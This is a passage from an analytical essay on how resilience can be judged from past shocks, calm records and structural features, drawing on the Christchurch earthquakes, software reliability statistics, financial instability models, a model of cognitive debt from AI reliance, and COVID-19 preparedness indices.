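A magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck 40 km west of Christchurch, New Zealand, at 4:35 am on 4 September 2010. It damaged many older brick and stone buildings but killed nobody. A magnitude 6.2 earthquake struck 6 km from the city centre at 12:51 pm on 22 February 2011, and 185 people died. The Canterbury Earthquakes Royal Commission describes both events in *Final Report Volume 7 Roles and Responsibilities*. Because the earthquakes also differed in time of day and distance from the city, their magnitudes and death tolls alone don't show whether Christchurch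 had become less resilient.

Luck explains part of the difference. The central streets were deserted when the first earthquake struck. GeoNet's *Magnitude 7.2*, a page on that event from New Zealand's earthquake monitoring service, says many people would almost certainly have died if it had struck at a busy time of day.

Severity explains more of it. *Reconnaissance observations* (Lai, 2011) reports that the September shaking in the city centre was about 50–60% of current design strength, the level that new buildings had to withstand, while the February shaking exceeded design strength by about 50%. The February earthquake, though lower in magnitude, therefore shook the centre two and a half to three times as hard, because it was much closer. Halekotte and colleagues warn that an assessor who leaves out severity may grade a system by its "recent level of exposure". Seismologists can measure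 shaking, but the severity of an AI failure is harder to define. It is not obvious whether losing every AI model for a day is a bigger shock than losing one widely used model for a month.

Luck can also determine how a shock ends. *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis* (Woo, 2018) describes the 1991 fire that destroyed more than 3,800 homes and killed 25 people in the hills east of San Francisco Bay. Fire crews could not contain it until the hot, dry wind changed. Woo estimates that the wind had a few percent chance of lasting another half-day, which would have caused far greater losses. A performance curve for that day would show a recovery, but it was the weather rather than the fire service that brought it about.

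Woo's remedy is to take a real event, vary the details that chance decided, and estimate the loss and probability of each version. This produces many curves from one event. It is especially useful after a lucky escape, because people who come through an event with little damage tend to become complacent. The method needs a model of how the event could have gone, so it is partly a simulation too.

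Christchurch also had outside help, which can mask a weakness, as the army helicopters did in Burley. About 250 volunteers, some 75 of them engineers, checked buildings in the days after the September earthquake, and engineers came from all over the country. When a magnitude 4.7 aftershock caused more damage on 26 December, inspectors were scarce. Many local engineers and council staff were on holiday, and the Canterbury Earthquakes Royal Commission found that the volunteers were difficult to use because the city had not declared an emergency. The September response therefore showed what Christchurch could do when people from the rest of New Zealand were available to help.

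### How a shock changes the system it tests

After the September earthquake, inspectors put a green sticker on the six-storey Canterbury Television building, according to the Earthquake Engineering Research Institute's *Post-quake Inspections Mislead Building Occupants in Christchurch* (2018). RNZ, the national broadcaster, reported from the later inquiry that the first inspection covered only the outside. In February the building collapsed and killed 115 people.

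The inspectors followed accepted practice and looked for visible damage. This practice was based on the assumption that a building without significant damage from the main earthquake could withstand an aftershock one magnitude smaller. According to the Canterbury Earthquakes Royal Commission, neither the television building nor another office building, where 18 people died, showed significant damage before it collapsed. Both were brittle because they lacked the structural detailing that lets a building deform a lot without collapsing.

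The Commission's report compares two hypothetical buildings to explain the danger. One is fairly strong but brittle, and may lose its strength in aftershocks much weaker than the first earthquake. The other is weaker but ductile, so it can bend without breaking and continue to perform safely. An inspector who tested only their strength after the first earthquake would prefer the brittle one. The Commission concluded that finding such a critical weakness is more important than measuring strength.

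So a system can come through a shock with its performance intact but its capacity reduced, like the grid that loses a spare power line. A shock can also reduce a system's performance without reducing its capacity. Research for the US Federal Emergency Management Agency found that buildings with damaged structural parts generally kept their earlier capacity, provided that the parts had not lost strength, because a larger earthquake would have caused the same damage in its opening moments anyway. Many buildings damaged in the September earthquake did fall in the February one, but the February shaking was so much stronger that some of them might have fallen even without the earlier damage.

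People change between shocks as well. The team managing the February inspections had more resources than the September team and a formal roster to keep staff alert, partly because of lessons from September. By February, the city had some weaker buildings and better-organised inspectors, and a curve from September could not have shown the net effect of those changes.

### Back to what?

The Bruneau measure needs a level to count as 100%. Engineers usually use the level just before the disruption. *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) instead uses the performance expected without the disruption, which an expert can specify. The two levels differ when the system was already changing. Suppose the storm delayed a new wing that would have opened that day and raised the coastal hospital network's capacity by a tenth. The network lost 200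 percentage-point-days measured against the old level, but 300 in the first ten days measured against the expected level, plus another 10 each day after that until the wing opens.

The choice of baseline matters more with AI, because AI can raise everyday performance while weakening people's performance without it. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026) applies the area measure to people whose AI assistance becomes unreliable. It divides each person's performance by their level before the disturbance and examines how much the results depend on the definition of that baseline. The choice can change the result a lot. Suppose a radiology team read 100 scans a day before it adopted AI, reads 200 with AI, and manages 90 when the AI fails. Its output is down 55% from the day before the failure but only 10% from before it adopted AI.

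Both figures are correct. The 55% is the disruption that patients will notice. The 10% is closer to how much fallback capacity the team has lost by adopting AI, where fallback capacity means what people and institutions can still do when the AI they normally use is absent or wrong. Reporting only the 55% makes AI look much more damaging to resilience than a comparison with an AI-free team would.

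After a very large shock, there may be no sensible baseline left. Sword-Daniels, in *Too complex to measure?*, asks how anyone can know that a place has recovered if it looks different from before, and notes that there is little evidence on when and how recovery happens. Two weeks after the February earthquake, Lai reported that between a sixth and a fifth of Christchurch's people had left, some of them permanently. If a hospital's catchment area permanently loses a sixth of its people and the hospital treats everyone who remains, it has fully recovered relative to need, but the number of patients it treats stays at about 83% of its earlier level and its measured loss keeps accumulating.

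### What one large shock can settle

A single shock of known severity can still set a lower or upper limit on how much a system could withstand at the time. The shock's severity is a lower limit if the system kept its functions without a lucky break or outside help, and an upper limit if it failed. A building in central Christchurch that stood in the September earthquake and fell in the February one had a capacity between roughly 55% and 150% of design strength, assuming that the September earthquake had not weakened it.

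That range includes both a building that met the current standard and one that fell far short, so the February collapse could not by itself prove that the television building was badly designed. The Canterbury Earthquakes Royal Commission attributed the failure largely to inadequate design, but it relied on evidence about the structure, and those defects were present before either earthquake. Experienced engineers testified that the council engineer who checked the plans could not reasonably have identified some of them.

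Chance loosens the limits further, because a town that copes with only half of all storms of a certain size still has an even chance of getting through any one of them. At the usual 95% confidence level, one success shows only that the town's chance of coping with such a storm was at least 5%.

The limits also apply only to shocks of the same kind, measured on a scale that tracks what causes the harm. Judged by magnitude alone, Christchurch should have been able to survive the February earthquake, because it had survived a larger one in September. If a country's hospitals got through a month without AI, that would be good evidence about outages of that length and breadth at that date. It would be much weaker evidence about AI systems that keep running but give wrong answers, or about the same outage five years later, after the doctors who remembered the old methods had retired.

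## What a long calm record can and cannot show

Most societies have never been through a test like a month without AI, so a run of years in which nothing essential failed may not be a sign of strength.

The chance that a society collapses in a given year is the chance that a shock comes multiplied by the chance that the society fails if one does. Only the second depends on resilience, but a record of collapses reflects both. Suppose one country faces a shock every 50 years on average and has a 10% chance of collapsing each time, while a more sheltered country faces one every 450 years and has a 90% chance. Each will collapse about once in 500 years, so even centuries of records may not reveal which is more fragile if they include only collapses.

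### Twenty years without a collapse

Now suppose the observer knows how often shocks come. They arrive with a probability of 2% a year. A fragile society collapses in 90% of them and a resilient one in 10%, so the fragile society has a 1.8% chance of collapsing in any year and the resilient one a 0.2% chance. Their chances of getting through twenty years without a collapse are:

fragile: 0.982²⁰ ≈ 0.70

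resilient: 0.998²⁰ ≈ 0.96

By Bayes' rule, the observer multiplies the prior odds by the ratio of these two numbers, which is about 1.4. After twenty quiet years, someone who began with even odds would be 58% confident that the society is resilient, up from 50%.

Twenty calm years are weak evidence of resilience because there is a two-in-three chance that no shock came in that time, and an untested society looks the same whether it is fragile or resilient. If the observer knows that no shock came, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 and the record gives no evidence either way.

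| What the observer knows | Odds of resilience multiplied by | Confidence in resilience, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years, no shock | 1 | 50% |
| 20 years, no collapse, shocks not recorded | 1.4 | 58% |
| One shock, no collapse | 9 | 90% |
| Two shocks, no collapse | 81 | 99% |

An observer who did not know when shocks had occurred would need about 136 years without a collapse to learn as much as they would from one shock that the society survived. A government that wants to know how resilient its hospitals are should therefore keep a careful log of the disturbances they have faced, because it can learn very little from the number of quiet years.

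Officials have to record the severity of each shock accurately. Suppose they log a moderate storm as a shock, but a fragile society would survive it 80% of the time and a resilient one 99%. Surviving that storm multiplies the odds that the society is resilient by only about 1.2, so anyone who used the 9 in the table would be far too confident.

### Counting the shocks survived

The table assumes the two collapse rates are known, but they usually aren't. The practical question is how high the failure rate could be when no failure has happened yet. Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three. After *n* independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*.

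Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, gives the derivation. If the failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

After thirty shocks without a failure, the failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 10%, and it takes about 300 to lower that limit to 1%. Doctors have the same problem with new operations. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder aimed particularly at surgeons, credits the rule behind these figures to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley and warns against assuming that a technique is safe because it has not yet harmed anyone.

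The rule should be applied to shocks, though it is easy to count years by mistake. Twenty years without a collapse give an upper limit of about 15% on the chance of collapse *per year*. The fragile society in the example has an annual chance of 1.8%, far below that limit, and ruling it out would take around 165 years without a collapse. But if the chance of a shock is 2% a year, a single society would need 15,000 years to face 300 shocks.

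Researchers could accumulate shocks faster by pooling countries. Together, 150 countries would face about three shocks a year and reach 300 shocks within a century. But the pooled figure would be an average, and countries differ from one another much more than hospitals do.

### The same limit in safety-critical software

Software engineers worked through this problem in the early 1990s, when computers were taking over the controls of airliners. Critical aircraft systems were usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

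Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what an engineer may conclude when a program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. For an engineer with no prior knowledge of the program, and assuming a constant failure rate, they derived the probability that it will run for a further *t* hours:

*R*(*t*) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, the probability is one half, so a program that has worked for 1,000 hours has an even chance of working for another 1,000. For an even chance of a billion hours without failure, the engineer would first have to watch the program run that long, about 114,000 years.

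Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but then most of the confidence comes from that knowledge and not from the test. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, an engineer who wants an even chance of a million failure-free hours, but will test for only a thousand, essentially has to believe in the million hours before the test begins. Littlewood and Strigini attribute this to a shortage of evidence and doubt that better statistics could make up for it. Faults can also be very hard to detect. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

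Butler and Finelli (1991), in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, calculated the testing time for a similar target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Waiting for one failure would take an average of 1.14 million years with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

Littlewood and Strigini also showed that using several versions of a program does not avoid the testing problem. Suppose three teams each write their own version, and a voting mechanism overrules any version that disagrees with the other two. If each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But to establish independence by experiment, engineers would have to measure how often versions fail together at rates as low as the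 original target, which again takes an impossible amount of testing. Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separately written versions failed together more often than independence implies, possibly because an input that is hard for one team is often hard for the others. A bank that plans to switch to a second AI provider when the first one fails is also assuming that the failures are independent.

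Faster computers have loosened the limit but not removed it. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini wrote that engineers could now simulate very long tests, but that the main doubt was now whether the simulated test could be trusted. They also objected to readers who credited them with a fixed numerical limit. What anyone can claim depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence required.

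### When calm makes a system weaker

All of these calculations assume that the system being observed stays the same. That is often a fair assumption for software, because a program does not wear out and its faults are there from the start, as Butler and Finelli point out. A society can change a great deal in twenty years, and the calm may be one of the causes, as it was when Burley stopped holding drills.

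Even slow change can reverse what a calm record implies. In the earlier example, the observer starts with even odds that a society is resilient. If a resilient society also has a 2% chance each year of turning fragile, because it cuts back on precautions it never seems to need, then after twenty years without a collapse the observer's confidence in resilience should fall from 50% to about 40%, rather than rise to 58% as it would without decay. At a yearly chance of about 0.8%, the decay offsets the evidence from the calm and confidence stays at 50%. A long calm may therefore be weak evidence for or against resilience, depending on a rate of decay that the record doesn't contain.

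Financial economists have the best-developed account of why such decay might happen. Minsky (1992), in *The Financial Instability Hypothesis*, sorted borrowers into three groups. *Hedge* borrowers can make all their payments, including repaying the loan, out of income. *Speculative* borrowers can pay the interest but must take out new loans to repay old ones. *Ponzi* borrowers cannot cover even the interest and must borrow more or sell assets to pay it.

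Suppose three firms each earn $10 million a year. The first owes $8 million in interest and repayments. The second, a speculative borrower, owes $6 million in interest and has a $50 million loan falling due, which it will replace with a new one. The third, a Ponzi borrower, owes $12 million in interest alone and borrows the difference. While credit is easy, all three pay on time, and a bank that looked only at payment histories would rate them equally. If interest rates then double, the second firm's interest bill rises to $12 million and it becomes a Ponzi borrower too. Such firms have to sell assets to raise cash, and when many sell at once, prices can collapse.

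Minsky argued that long prosperity moves an economy from mostly hedge finance towards speculative and Ponzi finance, so the economy becomes unstable without any outside shock. The shift does not appear in the record of payments, but it does appear in firms' accounts when their income is compared with what they owe.

This can happen even when people remember that bad times can return, as Brunnermeier and Sannikov (2014) showed in *A Macroeconomic Model with a Financial Sector*. Skilled investors in their model borrow to buy productive assets and keep some of their own money as a cushion against losses. They anticipate shocks correctly, but the cushion is costly to hold, so they sensibly shrink it and borrow more when the outside world becomes less risky. A large enough loss then forces them to sell assets to less skilled owners, which lowers prices and causes further losses.

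Brunnermeier and Sannikov call this result the *volatility paradox*. When they cut the outside risk in their model from 10% to 0.1%, the peak volatility generated by the system itself fell only from 6.6% to 6.3%. The typical time from normal conditions to the start of forced selling first lengthened, then shrank to about an eighth of its original length. The share of time in which assets were misallocated fell from 14% to about 3%, but nearly all of that improvement came as outside risk fell from 10% to 1%.

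Historical data also support this. In *Learning from history*, Danielsson, Valenzuela and Zer (2018) assembled stock market data from 60 countries, going back as far as 211 years. They found that prolonged low volatility predicted banking crises, including crises in data they had not used to fit the prediction, while the level of volatility alone did not. Lending and borrowing grew too far in quiet periods. This is probably the clearest case of a calm record containing information about fragility, and it shows long calm as a sign of danger, which is the opposite of the naive reading.

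But establishing this took data from two centuries of crises in dozens of countries. With hindsight, it is easy to find an indicator that would have predicted the 2008 crisis, because researchers have many indicators to choose from and only one event to match (Federal Reserve, 2018). Anyone who proposes a warning sign for AI-related collapse doesn't have even one such event to fit it to.

### Quiet states and turbulent ones

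*The Calm Before the Storm* (Taleb and Treverton, 2015) extended the argument from banks to governments. In early 2011 Syria looked stable after four decades under one family, while Lebanon had been through fifteen years of civil war and the assassination of a former prime minister. By the end of 2013 more than 100,000 people had died in Syria's civil war. Lebanon took in large numbers of refugees from that war, and its rate of violent death in 2013 was still lower than that of Washington, D.C.

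"The Calm Before the Storm" (Taleb and Treverton, 2015) argues that the best sign of future stability is moderate turmoil in the fairly recent past. It lists five sources of fragility: centralised government, an undiversified economy, heavy debt, a lack of political change, and no record of surviving a large shock. The first three are structural, and an analyst can look them up in a calm year. The last two concern the country's record, and a record without turmoil counts against the country.

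Taleb and Treverton give two reasons why surviving a shock is a good sign. The first is that survival reveals strength that nobody could have discovered otherwise, which agrees with the nine-to-one ratio in the Bayesian example. The second is that countries learn from shocks, adjust their institutions and come out stronger. This second reason is much less secure, because a shock can also weaken a system, as the first earthquake weakened some buildings in Christchurch.

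A comparison of two countries, chosen after one had collapsed, is also weak evidence for a general rule. Lebanon fell into a severe banking and currency crisis in 2019. This doesn't refute the essay, which was about withstanding a war next door, but it illustrates that surviving one kind of shock is little evidence that a country will survive another. Taleb and Treverton say that their markers work best as warnings and that no method can show with high confidence that a country is stable.

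### Cognitive debt: a model of calm and AI

*Cognitive Debt* (Meng, 2026) applies Minsky's idea to people who use AI at work. Meng uses a mathematical model to set out exactly what would have to be true for calm years with AI to hide growing fragility.

Each person in the model has a stock of *cognitive capital*, *k*, the ability to reason and check work without AI. Each also has a stock of *cognitive debt*, *b*, the work they produced with AI and could not reproduce, verify or correct on their own. In every period they choose *a*, the share of demanding mental steps they hand to AI, and how much time to spend practising without it.

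In a normal period, a person's output is

*y* = *k* × *G*(*a*, *q*)

where *q* is the quality of the AI and *G* is a multiplier. It equals 1 for someone who uses no AI and rises with use, by less and less each time. In a stress period, the output is

*y* = *k* × *G*(*a*, *q* × *s*) − *κ* × *z* × *b*

Stress could be an outage, a serious AI error in a critical task, a problem unlike anything the AI was trained on, or an audit in which people must justify their work from first principles. The factor *s*, which is below 1, lowers the AI's effective quality. The last term is the loss caused by the debt. This loss grows with *z*, the severity of the stress, and is scaled by *κ*, a constant for how exposed people are.

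The debt *b* appears only in the second equation. Suppose Ana and Ben both have a skill of 10, and AI doubles what they produce in normal periods. Each then has an output of 20, so a manager comparing their output could not tell them apart. But Ana's debt is 1 and Ben's is 8. Under stress the multiplier falls to 1.2, and each unit of debt reduces output by one. Ana's output drops to 11 and Ben's to 4.

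A loss of skill can leave output unchanged, even though skill appears in the first equation. If Ben's skill falls from 10 to 8 while heavier use of AI raises his multiplier from 2 to 2.5, his output is still 20. To see the change, the manager would have to ask Ben to do some work without AI.

Each period, skill fades at a fixed rate, and people rebuild it by doing mental work themselves or by deliberate practice. Debt compounds like a loan, grows faster the more work people hand to AI, and shrinks with practice. The chance of a crisis depends on the ratio of total debt to total skill, which Meng calls cognitive leverage, and on how much everyone relies on the same few AI systems.

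People in the model can see neither the leverage nor the true risk. They estimate the risk from how often crises have happened:

new estimate = (1 − *λ*) × old estimate + *λ* × (1 if there was a crisis, 0 if not)

Here *λ* is the learning rate. With *λ* = 0.1, someone who starts with a risk estimate of 10% lowers it to 9% after one calm period, 8.1% after two and about 3.5% after ten. A crisis in the eleventh period would raise the estimate to 13%.

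As perceived risk falls, people hand more work to AI because they see less need to keep their own skills as insurance. They practise less reasoning and pile up more debt, which raises leverage and therefore the true risk. Meng proves that, under the model's assumptions, perceived risk falls below true risk if the calm lasts long enough. In a simulation of 80 periods without a crisis, perceived risk starts at 30% and falls steadily while true risk climbs past it.

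The proof requires strong assumptions. Debt must compound faster than skill fades, and at high levels of AI use, people must learn too little from their remaining unaided work to keep up. Meng also assumes that AI gets worse as people rely on it, partly because developers train new systems on the output of old ones. That would discourage use, so the proof also requires that falling fear of a crisis increases use more than falling quality reduces it. The step that shows leverage rising omits deliberate practice, although Meng notes elsewhere that leverage drifts upward only if people do not reduce the debt through such practice.

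Meng's treatment of AI quality is hard to reconcile with recent experience, since AI systems have been improving quickly. Better AI would not break the loop, because in the model people use more of it. It might well make crises rarer, but it cannot directly lower the risk in the model, because Meng's formula for the chance of a crisis includes only leverage and market concentration. A version that included this effect could give a very different answer about whether true risk rises during a calm.

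Meng's argument depends even more on the belief rule. The paper acknowledges that someone who understood the whole system, and who inferred the growth of leverage from the lack of crises, would not necessarily lower their estimate of risk during a calm. The gap between perceived and true risk arises because people use the wrong rule. In Brunnermeier and Sannikov's model, by contrast, investors understand their risks and reduce their cushions anyway. Meng's explanation also suggests a remedy, which is to make leverage visible so that people do not have to guess at risk from the frequency of crises. Meng proposes professional examinations without AI, which would measure *k* directly.

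None of the model's quantities has been estimated from data. Meng chose the values used in the simulations and calls the size of the real-world effect "an open question". The model shows that AI *could* produce a calm that hides growing fragility, and which measurements would reveal that fragility. Only experiments can establish whether people lose skills when they rely on AI, and how fast.

### Available but wrong

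A calm record can also mislead when failures go unnoticed. Meng's belief rule, like every calculation above, starts from a list of the periods in which something failed. That list is easy to keep for many machines, because a failed pump, for example, stops pumping. But an AI system can keep answering when it fails, so some of its failures may be missing from the list.

In *The AI Resilience Gap*, Shelby (2026) calls this silent degradation and gives the example of a lender that uses a model to score loan applications. The lender gradually moves into a new group of customers who differ from those in the model's training data. The model still scores every application on time, and every measure of availability looks normal, but the scores become less and less accurate for the new customers. British financial regulators require firms to set a limit on how much disruption each important service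 can tolerate. If the lender has set its limit as a number of hours offline, the inaccurate scores do not breach it, because the service never went offline.

The example is hypothetical, but the mechanism is common. Suppose the model predicts that 5% of the new customers will default, and 10% do. Borrowers take time to fall behind, so the lender could approve loans for a year or more before the losses appeared in its accounts. During that time its record would look calm, and under Meng's rule its staff would grow more confident.

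Missed failures also weaken the rule of three. Suppose a hospital's AI system has handled 300 emergencies with no recorded error. If staff would have noticed every error, the error rate is probably below 1%. If they would have noticed only one in five, the rate could be as high as 5%. Staff may also catch a smaller share of errors as they lose the habit of checking, which would make the record look better while care was getting worse.

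Shelby recommends that firms monitor whether a model's inputs have changed and whether its predictions match outcomes, and that they decide in advance how inaccurate it must become before they treat it as failed. A lender can also ask experienced underwriters to assess a random sample of applications without seeing the model's scores. That would expose some of the model's errors well before the loans went bad, provided the lender still employs people who can judge an application without the model.

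## Inferring resilience from a society's structure

An assessor might be able to predict how a society would cope with a shock by working out which features would make it hold up or fail (the causal basis of its resilience) and measuring them in a calm period. For example, anyone with access to a lender's staff list can check whether it still employs people who can judge a loan application.

This reasoning can go wrong at any step. For example, an assessor may see that nurses are a hospital's weak point but not know how many nurses the hospital would need in a shock.

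### Features that could make a society resilient

Spare capacity absorbs extra demand and replaces what a shock destroys. A hospital can measure its spare capacity as the number of extra patients it could treat before running out of beds or staff. Counting only beds is easier but misleading, because empty beds are no use without nurses. Spare capacity may matter for only part of a shock. *Covid-19* (Casey, 2023) compared mainly advanced countries and found that hospital bed availability mattered for death rates until new variants appeared in late 2020, but not afterwards.

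Redundancy means having a second component that can do the same job. An assessor can count how many components would have to fail before the function stopped. But the count is too high if the backups share a weakness. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike, an American security software company, disrupted Australian banks, airlines, police, media and telecommunications at once, and backup computers running the same software gave firms no protection against the fault. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025) puts the losses at more than a billion Australian dollars.

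A backup helps much less when it shares even some causes of failure with the main system. Suppose the two systems are each down on 1% of days. Both are down on one day in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but on about one day in 200 if half of each system's failures come from a supplier they share.

Diversity makes shared failures less likely, because the components do the same job in different ways. One measure is the effective number of suppliers. If the suppliers' market shares are *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on, it equals

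1 / (*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²)

Three suppliers that each hold a third of the market count as 3. If one holds 80% and the others hold 10% each, they count as about 1.5.

Diversity has drawbacks that this number doesn't measure. If neighbouring hospitals all use different record systems, one software fault can't stop them all, but moving 200 patients between them in a night takes longer because staff have to retype the records. Diversity can also be a sign of trouble. In *Assessing resilience*, a paper for the Overseas Development Institute in London, Levine (2014) notes that several resilience measures score households higher for having many sources of income. Yet poor households often have more sources than better-off ones, because hardship forces them to take on extra work. Having several sources also gives little protection against drought if one drought would ruin them all.

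Modularity means dividing a system into parts with few links between them, so that trouble in one part stays there. A simple measure is the largest share of a service that a single failure could stop. But help travels along the same links as trouble, so isolation does not always protect people. Levine reports two contrasting cases from 2008, when world food prices jumped. Ugandans relied heavily on cassava, sweet potatoes and green bananas, which are hard to export from a landlocked country, and prices there rose relatively little. In many parts of Ethiopia, poor links between markets made things worse, and prices rose several times more than on the world market.

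Trust helps because many emergency measures work only if most people follow them, and people are more willing to do so if they believe officials and expect their neighbours to do the same. Researchers measure trust by asking survey respondents whether most people can be trusted. But trusting people may also follow bad advice, and such a general question can miss the relationships that matter in a particular emergency.

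A heatwave killed 739 people in Chicago in July 1995. As Levine recounts, eight of the ten areas with the highest death rates were poor and violent and lacked air conditioning, but the same was true of three of the ten areas with the lowest death rates. When researchers compared two similar neighbouring areas, they found a difference in street life, which the areas' profiles had not included. Many people had died in the area where shops had closed and residents had moved away. In the other, people still had reasons to spend time on the street, they knew one another, and fewer died alone.

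Fallback capacity is the feature most directly at risk from AI. A reasonable measure is the share of normal work that staff completed the last time they had to work without AI. Plans and qualifications are easier to count, but they can exist without recent practice. Australia has had a national health plan for chemical and biological incidents since 2018, but Gandhi and colleagues cite a survey of six Queensland hospitals in which only two had run training for such incidents in the previous year.

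A count of current staff can also miss a shortage that is years away. Price (2026), in *Preparedness for the AI Era Requires a Reserve of Critical Workers*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, warns that training and career pipelines could collapse if governments or employers assume that permanent automation is coming soon. This could happen even if the automation never came. The number of qualified workers might look adequate until the present generation retired, so an assessor should also count trainees.

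### Surrogates and the models behind them

In 2005, the ecologists Carpenter, Westley and Turner proposed calling such measures "surrogates" for resilience. According to Coastal Cluster's *Surrogates for resilience of social-ecological systems*, a summary of their article, they chose the word over "indicators" to acknowledge that resilience may not be directly measurable. Measuring it requires knowing where the threshold between two states lies, and finding a threshold usually means crossing it. The ecologists suggested developing surrogates by consulting people who know the system, exploring models, studying the system's history and comparing cases.

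Ecologists can also derive surrogates from a simple model. They first decide what has to persist and which shock might threaten it, then identify the variables involved, especially slow-changing ones, and how they affect one another. A model of these relationships shows where a threshold might lie and which measurable quantities determine how close the system is to it. For the farm-country lakes, soil phosphorus is one such quantity.

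The same procedure works for Burley's hospital. Suppose it needs 60 nurses who can work from paper charts to get through a week without power. It has 120 when the drills stop, and a tenth of those remaining leave each year. After *n* years it has

120 × 0.9ⁿ

of them, or 64 after six years and 57 after seven. The hospital therefore becomes unable to cope in the seventh year. The number of trained nurses and the rate at which they leave are both good surrogates, and the hospital can find them in its personnel files. Waiting times do not appear in the model at all.

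The weakest part of the model is the figure of 60. If the hospital needed 80, it would lose the ability to cope in the fourth year. The council could improve the estimate by running one ward on paper for a day, or by asking hospitals that have been through a blackout. The model also leaves out the fact that nurses who know the old method teach it to new ones. Once very few remain, the hospital may struggle to restart the drills even if the council pays for them.

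### How the Global Health Security Index did against COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic has been the largest test of structural proxies so far. The Global Health Security Index, which scores countries' readiness for epidemics from 0 to 100, came out in October 2019, at about the time the pandemic started. It covers prevention, detection, response, the health system, compliance with international norms, and the wider political and social environment. According to *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, an early comparison of countries' preparedness with their COVID-19 deaths, the United States came first with 83.5 and the average score was 40.2.

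Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, examined the larger countries of the European Union plus the United Kingdom and found that countries with higher scores on the index tended to have higher death rates early in the pandemic, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that countries with higher scores tended to have lower death rates. The scores were the same throughout, so judging the index after six months would have led to the opposite conclusion from judging it the following summer.

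*Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, *The Lancet*, 2022) reports a much broader test, covering 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. The researchers analysed infections per person separately from deaths per infection. They first estimated what each country's figures would have been if it had been average in things governments mostly can't control, such as age structure, altitude and national income. They then tested whether 28 measures of preparedness, health care, government and society could account for the remaining differences.

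Neither the index nor any of its components had a meaningful association with either outcome. Hospital beds per person did not help explain the differences either. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic all scored low on preparedness but had low adjusted rates of both infection and death. Bollyky and colleagues suggest that the index fails to account for poor leadership and dysfunctional politics, which can keep officials from acting on a laboratory network's results in time to save lives.

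Defenders of the index have two good objections to the simpler comparisons. The first is that countries differ in how completely they count deaths. Suppose COVID-19 kills 2,000 people per million in each of two countries. If the better-prepared country identifies 90% of these deaths and the other only 40%, they report 1,800 and 800 per million. The better-prepared country then appears to have done worse, partly because it was good at detecting disease, which raises its score on the index.

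The other objection is that COVID-19 was far more dangerous to old people, and many well-prepared countries have old populations. Bollyky and colleagues estimated that the virus killed about 0.5 of every 1,000 people infected in Singapore and 16.6 in Portugal. Age structure accounted for about 47% of the variation between countries, with a wide uncertainty range of 18% to 68%.

Correcting for these problems improves the index's record. Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, adjusted excess deaths for under-reporting and age and found that countries with higher scores had lower mortality. Bell and Nuzzo, who co-wrote the paper, also produced the 2021 edition of the index, but another paper supports their finding. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*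 found that the association between preparedness and COVID-19 deaths changed from slightly positive to negative after similar adjustments.

But Bollyky and colleagues had also corrected for reporting and age, so these corrections cannot fully explain why they found no association. Their adjustment for national income is probably part of the reason. Rich countries generally score higher on the index. If wealth pays for preparedness, which then saves lives, adjusting for income also removes some of the effect of preparedness. But if wealth saves lives in other ways, not adjusting for it overstates the benefit of what the index measures.

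Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, found that across 59 countries, higher index scores went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Within advanced and emerging economies separately, the association was weaker and not statistically significant in most years. Smaller groups make any association harder to detect, but the result suggests that the index is mainly a rough measure of how rich and well run a country is. If so, it would be of little help in comparing the resilience of two countries at the same level of development.

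This study and the one on data completeness also used the 2021 edition of the index, which came out after the pandemic had begun. By then, assessors could have seen how countries were coping, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the index predicts than results from the 2019 edition.

Researchers writing for the PHCC, a public health centre in New Zealand, concluded that the index did predict pandemic outcomes for countries that are not islands. They found stark differences between islands and other countries, and argued that measures of preparedness should give more weight to border controls. Being an island is a structural feature visible before a shock, but how much it helps depends on whether the shock has to cross a border.

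### Trust did better, for infections

In Bollyky and colleagues' analysis, countries where more people trusted one another had fewer infections, as did countries with more trust in government. Trust between people accounted for about 16.5% of the variation in infections and trust in government for about 7.4%. If the relationship were causal, raising trust between people to at least Denmark's level in every country would have reduced infections worldwide by about 40%, and doing the same for trust in government would have reduced them by about 13%. Neither kind of trust was associated with deaths per infection, which makes sense if trust works by changing how people behave before they fall ill.

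Bollyky and colleagues tested each measure separately, and countries with little trust between people also tend to have more inequality and corruption, so the apparent effect of trust may be due to something else, such as inequality or corruption. The researchers say their study was not designed to establish causes. The infection figures were also estimates, from a model that combined deaths, hospital records, reported cases and antibody surveys.

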